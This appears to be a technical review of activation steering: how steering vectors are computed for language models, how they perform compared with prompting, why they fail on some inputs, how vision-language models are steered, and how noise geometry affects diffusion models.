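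All these formulas find a direction that detects the concept and rely on the same direction to produce it. Direct optimisation drops that assumption. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, include a version that freezes the model and searches for the v that maximises

Σ_t log P(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1}, with v added),

where y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of example responses that show the concept. This needs gradients through the model, and the vector may fit peculiarities of the examples. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector to detect and steer together. It measures how strongly each token's state projects onto v, averages the k largest values and uses that average as the strength of the push during training. A penalty keeps the remaining projections small.

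No single way of computing steering vectors works best for every task. In early tests of RFM steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Beaglehole and colleagues used vectors to make the models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. RFMs did best, followed by linear and logistic regression, with the mean difference further behind. Principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, produced no valid programs. Yet all the methods worked about equally well for translating between human languages. Akar notes a similar disagreement in the literature. Im and Li report that mean differences outperform other constructions, while Pres and colleagues argue that CAA works less well than earlier studies had suggested.

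### Five hundred concepts in open models

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin, *Science*, February 2026), which used RFMs to find and steer 512 concepts in large open models, including Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fall into five classes, and MIT News gives examples of each in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), fondness for a place (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace).

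The method needs little computing time or training data. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on a single A100 graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. For the conspiracy-theorist concept, the team trained on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not.

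Beaglehole and colleagues report that concept vectors transfer between human languages, and the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. They also report that vectors for different concepts can be combined, although previous studies had failed to combine vectors within one layer. In the early tests, they added weighted sums of vectors at every layer, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean style. They found newer and larger models more steerable. Steering also improved performance on some narrow tasks, such as translating Python into C++, and the paper claims larger gains than standard prompting achieved.

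To check GPT-4o's ratings, the team ran 15 randomly chosen steered JavaScript translations that had received full marks. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other ran after an extra bracket was removed. Another test used steering vectors to distinguish Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, an American football player. With the RFM vector for Isaac added, Llama answered a question about Cam's accomplishments by describing a mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. The linear-regression vector for Cam had a less specific effect. When asked what Newton was known for, the model credited him with the laws of motion and the invention of baseball.

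The team also trained an RFM on appliance reviews with ratings from 1 to 5, then steered the models as they reviewed 100 ordinary items. As α increased, the average rating moved from the bottom of the scale towards the top, with moderately negative and moderately positive reviews in between. This is some evidence that sentiment is linearly traversable. But these are averages, and an average of 3 could come from reviews that are half ones and half fives.

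In the publicised example for vision-language models, the team strengthened the conspiracy-theorist concept in one of the largest such models and asked about the origins of the "Blue Marble", a photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17. The model answered like a conspiracy theorist and, according to UC San Diego, attributed the image to a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. This shows that a vector can change how a model talks about an image, though it may not have changed how the model processed the image itself.

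### How much depends on one token

A later study by one of the same researchers makes the success rates harder to interpret. Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same 512 concepts, model (Llama 3.1 8B), RFM algorithm and scoring, and changed only the template token from which they recorded activations. The table gives the share of concepts they could steer.

| Token recorded | Fears | Fondness for a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
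|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the assistant's header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

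The original study used the marker that closes the header. Steering from that token works almost perfectly for moods and almost never for fears. Steering from the marker that opens the header works slightly better for fears than for moods. An experimenter who tried only one token could draw opposite conclusions about which concepts are linear, depending on which one they chose. The pattern was similar with mean differences, probes and principal components.

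The best token can vary by layer, and four candidates across 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose the token at each layer that attends most to the instruction that evokes the concept. This raises the average to 78.2%, compared with 73.5% for the best fixed token for each class, chosen with hindsight. Nearly all of that difference comes from the experts class.

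Their full method makes two further changes. An instruction to act afraid of marriage may have little effect on some prompts, so they train the predictor using the chosen token's attention to the instruction as the label, instead of labelling every prompt that contains the instruction as 1. They also steer only the layers where a statistical test finds unusually high attention to the instruction. With these changes, they steer about 95% of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, and they report improvements in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

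Since Radhakrishnan worked on both studies and the scoring is the same, the second study extends the first result and is not an independent replication. It also complicates the finding that larger models are more steerable. Templates differ between models, and Akar points out that this can change the best token, so some of the apparent difference in steerability could reflect how well one fixed choice of token suited each model.

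### Steering against prompting

Every vector in the 512-concept benchmark comes from prompts that instruct the model to show the concept. An obvious alternative is to keep the instruction in the prompt and skip the vector, which AxBench tests at scale.

Wu and colleagues worked with two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from a list of descriptions such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses, and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones.

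To test steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated answers at several strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to score it. A language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

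which is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with full marks for the concept and 1 for each of the others scores 1.2. A fluent answer that mentions the bridge throughout but ignores the question scores nothing.

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. Among the methods that act on activations, only ReFT-r1 was competitive with these two. The mean difference did worse at steering, although it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept.

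The benchmark also included sparse autoencoders, which had attracted attention because they find directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a very large dictionary, and another model writes a description of each feature. Wu and colleagues took their list of concepts from such descriptions, yet the autoencoders did worse than both ReFT-r1 and the mean difference at detection and steering. A wrong description would lower a feature's score, so the researchers also tried selecting features by how well they detected the concept in the training examples.

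The training data may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. Because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma the negative ones, the difference between their averages probably includes the difference between the two models' styles. AxBench also did not test RFMs, and its methods steered one layer at a time, while the Beaglehole team steered nearly all layers. AxBench therefore does not directly contradict the *Science* paper. But a convincing case for steering needs prompting as a baseline and a score that penalises damage to the answer, as in AxBench, and the 512-concept results do not meet that standard.

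*Mind the Coherence Gap*, a smaller comparison on different models, reaches a similar result. It tests Auto Steer, a feature-steering method from the company Goodfire, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The test covers ten goals with 30 prompts each, and a language model scores the strength of the behaviour and the loss of coherence. Plain prompting was about the best overall. Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the intended behaviour than prompting did, but it worked better when combined with a prompt.

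Steering will sometimes work better than prompting. The Python-to-C++ result suggests that some narrow abilities respond more to a vector than to an instruction, and users can adjust a vector's strength continuously. But when a sentence can describe the concept, prompting should come first.

### Why one vector fails on some inputs

The effect of steering varies more than average scores show. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that it depends on the dataset used to build the vector, the concept and the individual input. Braun later found that steering moved about a third of answers in the opposite direction to the one intended. Researchers have offered different explanations, which lead to different remedies.

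One explanation is that the concept has a direction, but the estimate of it is contaminated by other features. With thousands of features in one space, some overlap is unavoidable, and small overlaps add up. If a hundred equally strong features are active and have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, their total contribution along any chosen direction is typically √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, times the strength of one feature. Systematic differences between the example sets can add much more contamination. If contamination is the problem, better examples and a better choice of token should make steering more reliable.

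The token experiment is the best evidence for this account. Hundreds of concepts that had looked unsteerable could be steered in the same model with a single vector per layer, once the vector was taken from a better token. Braun's comparison of seven prompt types fits the account less well, because every type still produced some answers that moved in the wrong direction. However, Braun did not vary the token, and measured success on each question separately. The 512-concept benchmark tests whether a concept can be steered at all, so a concept can pass it and still fail on many individual prompts.

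A second explanation is that the change needed to express the concept differs from one input to another, perhaps because the feature follows a curve. Any fixed vector, even a perfect estimate of the average change, would then be wrong for many inputs.

Direct optimisation can help separate these explanations. It searches for whatever vector improves the output, so its result does not depend on a clean difference between two class averages. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* applies it to a small transformer, with 3 million parameters, trained to play an arithmetic game. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and may backtrack from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, a probe scores a correct solution higher than an incorrect one about 94% of the time.

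The probe's weights, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct final answers more likely all failed to improve the model's play consistently. In the residual stream, the optimised vectors were barely closer to the plane of the other two than random vectors would be. Contamination of a class average cannot explain why the optimised vectors failed. The result suggests that correctness has no single useful direction in this model, although the optimiser may have missed one. A model this small also may not represent correctness as a large one does.

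The third explanation accepts that every concept has a fixed direction but denies that a shared steering vector can control each input reliably. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* starts from the difference between an input's current representation r and a representation r_c of a fluent output that shows the concept:

v_d = r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_n a_n.

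Each a_i is the direction of one concept, and α_i is its contribution to the change. The vector v_d is the ideal change for that input and forms the axis of a cylinder. The contributions need not be parallel to the axis, but they add up to v_d, so their sideways parts must cancel. A real steering vector comes from many inputs, so it deviates from this axis. According to the hypothesis, the deviation helps steering if it favours the target concept's sideways part and hinders it if the other concepts' sideways parts dominate. A plane at right angles to the axis summarises the sideways directions, and its favourable regions are called "sensitive sectors".

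An example with two concepts shows why the outcome of steering is hard to predict. Suppose v_d is (2, 0), the sum of contributions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the steering vector is (1, 0.3), which points 17° above v_d. Steering should work if the target concept contributes (1, 1), because the vector tilts towards that contribution, but it may be weak or delayed if the target contributes (1, −1), because the vector tilts away from it and towards the other concept. The angle between v_d and the steering vector is the same for both inputs, so measuring it cannot distinguish them.

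The paper formalises this as an asymmetry. An experimenter who knows the axis can predict the size of the sideways deviation, but cannot infer from difference vectors whether it falls in a sensitive sector. The overall trend for a concept can therefore be predictable even when the result for one prompt is not. This would explain why geometric measures correlated with average steerability in work by Braun and by Bhattarai and Alhanai, but did not always track the outcome in later work by Bas and Novak.

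The paper reports the predicted structure in experiments with 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods. There are two reasons for caution about the theory. First, it describes an idealised space in which each point corresponds to one output, which is not true of the residual stream at a middle layer. Second, the mix of concepts behind an individual difference is hidden, so one can always attribute a failure to an unfavourable sector after the fact. The hypothesis is easier to test through its prediction about groups of vectors, which is that vectors at equal angles to an input's axis should have different effects depending on the direction in which they deviate from it.

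The explanations disagree about what should happen in three experiments.

| Explanation | Record at a better token or use cleaner examples | Optimise one vector on the output | Use a separate vector for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated direction | Most failures disappear | Works on most inputs | Adds little once the shared vector is clean |
| No single vector | Many failures remain | Still fails on many inputs | Works, with vectors that point in different directions |
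| Cylindrical hypothesis | The average improves, but some inputs still fail unpredictably | The average improves, but some inputs still fail unpredictably | Works if each vector follows that input's axis |

The first two experiments distinguish contamination from the alternatives. Distinguishing the alternatives from each other requires another test, such as trying to predict from an input's activations whether steering will fail. If a concept follows a curve, its useful direction depends on where the state lies, so failures should cluster in particular regions. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, there is no reason to expect such clusters. However, its proof rules out only prediction from difference vectors, so richer information about the input might still help.

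Different explanations may apply to different concepts. Poor extraction seems to explain the fears in the 512-concept benchmark, while correctness in the arithmetic game seems to have no usable vector.

### Which concepts steer well

Moods steer most reliably in the benchmark, with a 99% success rate when the recording comes from a suitable token. The language of the answer is also easy to steer. Every method in the early RFM tests could change it, and Akar relies on this ease in using German as a test behaviour. Single vectors could also produce poetic or Shakespearean style and change how favourable a review was. Personas were harder to steer. Even when the token was chosen by attention, steering worked for only 62.7% of them, compared with 78.6% of experts.

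The arithmetic game and the earlier study of medical errors suggest that correctness is much harder to steer than mood. A plausible reason is that a mood requires similar changes in almost any answer, such as warmer words and more exclamation marks, while each mistake needs a different correction and a fixed vector contains no information about which one. Where correctness depends on a general habit, such as checking a result before giving it, steering the habit may help. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* cites studies in which directions for reflection and for transitions between steps made answers more accurate.

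Steering requires access to the model's hidden states at every step of generation, so the Beaglehole team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego. Davarmanesh and colleagues call existing extraction methods "incredibly brittle". Their own method selects tokens by their attention to an instruction, so it depends on that instruction already evoking the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why a direction that detects a concept should also steer it, and they acknowledge that some concepts do not occupy linear subspaces. As a next step, they suggest adapting the steering to specific inputs, which a single fixed vector cannot do.

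## Steering vision-language models through their hidden states

In the "Blue Marble" example, a steering vector changed how a vision-language model wrote about a photograph. It is harder to change which objects and properties the model describes, so that it describes a red flower as blue or omits a pedestrian from a road scene. The steering rule stays the same, but the experimenter has to choose whether to steer at image or text positions, and usually needs pairs of images that differ in one concept.

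Vision-language models output text, so we can test steering by checking how it changes their descriptions of an image. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added a "fish" vector to a model's hidden states while it described an image of a table of fruit. The model then mentioned a glass that seemed to contain a fish, though it was unsure whether the fish was real. The vector may have changed the model's information about the image, or it may only have made the word "fish" more likely.

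The position of the vector helps separate these possibilities. A vector added at the image tokens in an early layer changes the information that attention carries from the image to later text tokens. A vector added at the last prompt token changes the state from which the model predicts the next word, so it can promote a word directly without changing the image tokens. A vector added at the other text tokens may change how the model interprets the question. Steering only the image tokens therefore gives the best evidence that the representation of the image has changed.

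### Four classes of visual concept

For each concept, Deng and colleagues took 100 pairs of images and averaged the differences between their hidden states at the last token. Closely matched images are harder to find than sentences that differ by a single word, and the quality of the pairs varied between the four classes of concept. They added each vector with α = 1 at one layer at a time and used GPT-4o to check whether the new description contained the concept. The table gives the success rate at the best layer for six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

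| Class | Positive images | Negative images | Mean success (range over models) | Best layers in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity (cat, apple) | Photographs with the object | The same photographs with the object edited out | 59% (40–65%) | One group in the middle, one near the end |
| Visual style (cartoon, oil painting) | Stylised copies | The originals | 26% (12–56%) | Spread throughout |
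| Emotion (awe, disgust) | Images that evoke the emotion | Images that evoke contentment | 75% (56–90%) | Middle |
| Abstract concept (justice, danger) | Photographs found with a keyword | Photographs found with its antonym | 25% (16–36%) | Late |

Emotions were the easiest to steer, as moods were in language models, while styles and abstract concepts were hard to steer. The best layers for steering were similar in the small and large Gemma models but differed between model families.

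Part of the difference between classes may come from the experiment's design. An edited photograph differs from its original mainly in the missing object, whereas a picture of a dove and a picture of a battlefield differ in almost everything, so the abstract vectors probably contain more unrelated content. The prompts may also have contributed. For emotions, the model had to describe the "emotional atmosphere", which makes an emotion word more likely, while for entities it only had to give a concise description.

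A comparison with real images casts further doubt on the idea that abstract concepts lack a direction. Deng and colleagues measured

ρ = (change in the concept word's logit when v is added to a negative image) / (change when the positive image replaces it).

Even for abstract concepts, ρ was between 0.78 and 0.88, so on average the vector reproduced most of the effect of a real example. Steering may fail to produce the word "justice" largely because pictures of justice seldom produce it either. Deng and colleagues concede that their linear assumption may not fully capture highly abstract concepts.

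They also claim that models store entities in a few layers and distribute abstract concepts over many. Their evidence is an index of how evenly steering successes are spread across the layers, where 0 means that they all occur in very few. It averages 0.07 for entities and 0.43 for abstract concepts. But a low background rate of apparent successes can raise this index a lot. Suppose steering succeeds half the time in 3 of 30 layers and never in the others, which gives an index of 0.1. If the judge also counts an extra 10% of descriptions as successes at every layer, the index rises to 0.7, although the vector still works in only those three layers. The judge's instructions allowed this, because a description could count as a success if the concept was already present without steering and remained.

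Subtracting an entity's vector made the models stop mentioning an object that was in the image, yet the object's "logit boost" (e raised to the change in its logit) reached 10⁶ to 10⁸ in the deeper layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by attending more to the image, though they acknowledge that they inferred this from its behaviour. A simpler possible explanation is that the boosts for other words were larger, which would make the object's word less likely despite its own boost. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 15 to every logit gives each word a boost of about 3 million and changes no probability.

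The image also affects whether a vector works. The same entity vectors succeeded more often in natural scenes than on a blank white image, even though the white image produced the largest logit boosts. Steering the last layers too strongly, at α = 5, filled the output with content related to the concept but often failed to produce a usable description.

In another experiment, Deng and colleagues computed a vector from geometry diagrams with and without the auxiliary lines that help solve the problems. Adding the vector raised the logits of words such as "parallel" but not of words such as "connect" or "extend", and it did not significantly improve the models' answers. The vector seems to describe the lines without encoding the procedure for using them. Similarly, a fixed vector could not supply the corrections that wrong answers need in a language model.

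### Swapping one concept for another

Adding "blue" to a picture of a red flower leaves the red in place. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, use a rule that exchanges the two. With v_A and v_B scaled to length 1, each image token h becomes

h' = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B.

The rule removes the component of h along concept A and adds the same amount along concept B. Suppose h = (3, 1, 2), the vector for red is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for blue is (0, 1, 0). Removing the red component of 3 leaves (0, 1, 2), and adding 3 along blue gives (0, 4, 2). A background patch at (0, 1, 2) has no red component, so it stays the same. The experimenter can therefore apply the rule to every image token without locating the flower or choosing a strength.

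If the concepts overlap, adding the new one during the swap restores part of the old one. For example, if the vector for blue is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the result is (1.8, 3.4, 2), which has 60% of the original red component. This fraction equals the cosine between the two vectors.

Savietto and colleagues applied the rule to the image tokens between the projector and the first language layer. They computed a "centroid" vector for each concept by averaging the tokens that showed it in synthetic images and subtracting the overall average. For comparison, they also used the weights of linear probes, before and after a correction that kept only the main directions in which the probe vectors varied. For combinations of six colours and six shapes, they kept ten directions, five for colour and five for shape, assuming that the two vary independently.

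| Swap | Vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in photographs | Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour, in photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, in photographs | Corrected probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Coloured shape, in synthetic scenes | Centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Coloured shape, in synthetic scenes | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
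| Coloured shape, in synthetic scenes | Corrected probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Shape, in photographs | Centroid | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| Shape, in photographs | Probe | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Shape, in photographs | Corrected probe | 9.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% |

The colour test used 60 photographs and 300 swaps. The vectors came from plain synthetic shapes with one exact shade per colour, so their success on photographs is good evidence that these models have usable colour directions. The test for coloured shapes was stricter. After a swap from a red square to a blue triangle, for example, the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square and still report an unrelated object correctly.

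Shapes in photographs were much harder to swap. Savietto and colleagues suggest this is because a clean synthetic circle has too little in common with a round swimming pool. Success also depended heavily on the original shape. In Qwen, swaps away from a star worked 86% of the time, compared with 1% for swaps away from a square.

The probes classified new images with at least 99.6% accuracy for colours and 98% for coloured shapes, but steering with their weights had little effect on Qwen or Gemma. The tool-use experiment showed the same gap between decoding and steering, though the swap rule may exaggerate it here. The size of each change depends on h · v_A, which can be small even when the probe separates the two classes well. The swap then barely moves the state, and the rule has no α to compensate.

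### Overlapping vectors and crowded scenes

Savietto and colleagues also tested whether overlap between concept vectors predicts mistakes when the models aren't steered. They showed the models scenes with up to about 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present. For each scene, they took the highest cosine between the target's vector and any other object's. They grouped scenes with similar cosines and calculated the accuracy in each group.

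Accuracy fell as the overlap grew, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. The models tended to miss a purple heart among similar objects, or to report one when the scene contained only purple stars and blue hearts. These correlations describe groups of scenes, so they overstate how well the cosine predicts a single answer. The cosine also depends mainly on whether two objects share a colour or a shape, so the result may show only that similar objects are easier to confuse, which one could predict without looking inside the model.

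A colour-matching task provides better evidence that the geometry itself matters. The models had to choose which of several coloured squares looked most like a sample. Their confidence correlated more strongly with the cosines between colour vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66), though the two measures predicted the models' choices about equally well. Neither experiment changed the overlap to see whether the errors changed too, so the evidence that overlap causes the errors is indirect.

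### Probe weights in driving scenes

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, had much more success with probe weights. They used a driving simulator to make scenes that differed in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present, how many traffic barrels there were or which of a truck's blinkers was on. They trained probes on five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, including two training variants of one model, and reused the probes' weights as steering vectors in the language layers.

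The researchers tested steering on scenes with the object close to the camera. At the first layer, they steered only the image tokens. For blinkers and a pedestrian's side of the road, they sometimes steered later layers, where they also changed the last token because it already contained information from the image.

For all models except DriveFusionQA, which is specialised for driving, steering changed the reported presence of a pedestrian or barrel in 94% to 100% of valid cases. For these models, the rates were 74% to 98% for the number of pedestrians, 43% to 71% for the number of barrels, 77% to 100% for blinkers and 88% to 100% for the side of the road. DriveFusionQA changed its count of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 cases, often making a generic remark about the car driving forward instead.

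The evidence is therefore quantitative, but the success rates were calculated leniently. Each rate comes from at most 50 images and excludes cases in which the original description did not mention the concept. Only five of DriveFusionQA's descriptions mentioned a barrel, for instance. The team tried five steering strengths on each image and counted a success if any of them worked while the rest of the description stayed accurate. If each strength independently worked 30% of the time, this rule would give a success rate of 83%. The table also omits the direction in which a pedestrian or bicycle was moving, because steering that concept did not have the expected effect. The probes had also detected this concept poorly.

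Even so, the near-perfect results for several concepts are surprising, given how badly probe weights performed in the colour experiments. The matched scenes had fewer irrelevant differences that the probes could pick up, and the search over strengths could compensate for a small projection. How a probe combines the image tokens may also matter. Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the tokens, while the main probes in the colour study learned to concentrate on a few. When Savietto and colleagues tried averaging for coloured shapes, probe accuracy in Qwen fell from 99.9% to 88%, but steering success rose from 0% to 53.5%. Steering success improved much less in the other two models.

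The probes in the driving study took standardised activations as input, with each dimension divided by its standard deviation σ. To return to the original coordinates, Theodoridis and colleagues divided the probe weights by σ. This is correct for a probe, but a steering vector is a displacement and should be multiplied by σ. The study's vectors still worked, but multiplying by σ might reduce the push needed relative to the normal variation of the states.

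Steering can change a model's answer about an image even if its answers did not follow the image before. When asked which blinker was on, InternVL3.5 answered at chance, although a probe on its last token was 99.9% accurate. Steering still reversed the reported blinker in 26 of 31 valid cases. The vector controlled whether the model said "left" or "right", even though the model usually failed to connect those words with the blinker information in its hidden states.

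### Vectors computed from text alone

Most vision-language models are built on a language model that has only processed text. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from these language models and added them to the corresponding vision-language models.

In a simple demonstration, the team gave PaliGemma2 10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B, the language model on which PaliGemma2 10B is based. As α increased, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange at about 50 and to red above 75. Because a vector learned from text had this effect when added only to image tokens, text and images must share at least part of a colour direction. The answers also followed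 the order of the hues, which is evidence of linear traversability over a short range.

Gan and colleagues then tried to make the models more accurate. They wrote short sentences, 20 per concept according to a forum post with the same title, and marked the word that expressed the concept, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". To get a vector for spatial relations, they subtracted the average hidden state at the other words from the average at the marked words. They chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 training questions and tested on 150 others. The table shows accuracy on questions about spatial relations.

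| Model | Text-only model | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best of 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| PaliGemma2 10B | Gemma 2 9B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Idefics3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |

The largest gain, 7.3 percentage points, is 11 of the 150 questions. Counting improved by at most 3.3 points, or five questions. The results on five other benchmarks are more persuasive, because Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength fixed and used a small sample only to choose the token positions. Mean-difference vectors raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. Much of the 7.6-point gain comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without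 CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points.

Prompting was the better method for making a language model write about a concept. It may help less here because the questions already ask about position or number, so telling the model to pay attention to them adds little.

The gains show that directions from the text-only model remain useful after training on images, but they are weaker evidence for shared visual directions than the colour demonstration. A general vector for spatial relations does not contain the answer "left" or "right". It might help the model represent positions in the image, or it might make the question's position words more prominent. The larger gains from steering text tokens fit the second possibility. Steering only the image tokens raised scores by 2.7 and 3.3 points in two models and lowered the third's by 0.7. A vector for attributes such as colour also improved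 answers about spatial relations, so some of the benefit may not be specific to the concept. The method cannot be used on a model that learned text and images together from the start, because there is no text-only model to take the vectors from.

### A module that computes the change

All these methods fix the directions in advance. Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, instead train a small module to compute a change from the current activations, while the vision-language model's own weights stay frozen. The update becomes

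x' = x + g(x),

where g can produce a different displacement for every input. The module learns from pairs of prompts that describe a desired behaviour and its opposite. It can adjust its effect across dimensions and layers, so the user does not have to search for one layer and one strength. Sivakumar and colleagues report better results than earlier interventions achieved, both in steering and in reducing hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that are not in the image.

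This gain does not show that the concepts lack a straight direction. A fixed vector is the special case g(x) = αv, so a more flexible module should be able to match it if training goes well. It might do better only by choosing a suitable strength for each input. The colour swap already does this without any training, since it can be written as

g(x) = (x · v_A)(v_B − v_A).

The size of the change depends on the input, but every change lies along the same line. The module is also trained on examples of the desired behaviour, whereas a mean difference is only calculated from two sets of activations. This training could account for some of the improvement.

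One could test whether the direction itself must vary by training three versions on the same examples: a single fixed vector, a fixed vector whose strength depends on the input, and the full module. If the second version matched the full module, one direction would be enough. If the full module did clearly better and its displacements pointed in different directions for different images, that would be evidence against a single steering direction for the concept.

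## Moving along directions in a diffusion model's noise

The earliest place to steer an image generator is the starting noise x_T, whose entries are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Training does not change this distribution, and the denoiser, which learns to turn such draws into images, may fail on other inputs. A vector added to the noise must therefore change the concept while keeping the result similar to a Gaussian draw.

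### Why nearly all noise has the same length

Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a 4 × 64 × 64 array, so x_T has 16,384 entries. Each squared entry has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the squared length has a mean of 16,384 and a standard deviation of √32,768, or about 181. The typical length is therefore 128, with a standard deviation of about 181 / (2 × 128), or 0.7. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a thin shell whose width stays roughly constant as the number of dimensions grows.

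Two independent draws are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within 0.01 of 0. The length of their average follows from Pythagoras:

‖(x_1 + x_2)/2‖ ≈ √(128² + 128²)/2 ≈ 90.5.

This length is below 128 by 53 times the usual spread. Even a mixture of 95% of one noise and 5% of the other has a length of 121.8, which is below 128 by about nine times the usual spread.

Steering adds a vector instead of averaging. If v has length 1, then

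‖x_T + αv‖ ≈ √(16,384 + α²).

A shift of 10 gives a length of about 128.4, well within the normal range. A shift of 30 gives 131.5, which is about five standard deviations above the normal length but within 3% of it. Averaging two noise samples cancels part of the noise, so the entries at the midpoint have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. A shift keeps all the noise and adds a pattern to it.

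In *NoiseDiffusion*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed why the missing noise matters. They added noise to an image at levels from 70 to 90, then denoised every version as if its level were 80. The version at level 80 came out well. Those with too much noise had artefacts, and those with too little were blurred and had lost features. An averaged x_T has the same problem as the versions with too little noise, because the denoiser treats it as full-strength noise when it is 29% weaker.

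Averaging moves the noise towards zero, and the denoiser never trains on inputs near there. So little of the space lies near zero that draws never land there, even though the Gaussian's density is highest at zero, at e^8192 times the density of a typical draw.

A shift can be unsafe even if the noise keeps a normal length. The component of fresh noise along any fixed unit vector v usually lies between −2 and 2, so a shift of 10 along v makes that component extreme while hardly changing the total length. The consequences depend on v. The shift changes each entry by only 0.08 if v is spread evenly over all 16,384 entries, but it moves a single entry by 10 if v is concentrated there.

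In *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) tested an even pattern by subtracting a constant from one channel and adding it to another in the top quarter of the starting noise. By the calculation above, a constant of 0.2 is a shift of about 9. They conclude that the denoiser is sensitive to such unexpected statistics. When they applied the same constants to the finished image code instead, only that quarter of the picture changed, and the change was hardly noticeable until the constant was large.

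### Repairing averages

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, follows the surface of the shell instead of cutting through it. With θ as the angle between two noises, the point a fraction λ of the way along is

x(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)θ) x_1 + sin(λθ) x_2] / sin θ.

For perpendicular noises, slerp weights each by 0.71 instead of 0.5 at the halfway point, which restores the length to 128. Slerp solves the length problem for two images but has no simple formula for three or more.

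Rescaling can combine any number of noises. It takes their weighted average and stretches it to length 128. When one noise has all the weight, this changes that noise slightly, because its length is usually not exactly 128. Another version avoids this by setting the length to the weighted average of the input noises' lengths.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, derive the scale from the weights instead. A weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian draws has variance w_1² + … + w_K² in every entry, so their Latent Optimal Linear combinations (LOL) divide by its square root:

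z = (w_1 x_1 + … + w_K x_K) / √(w_1² + … + w_K²).

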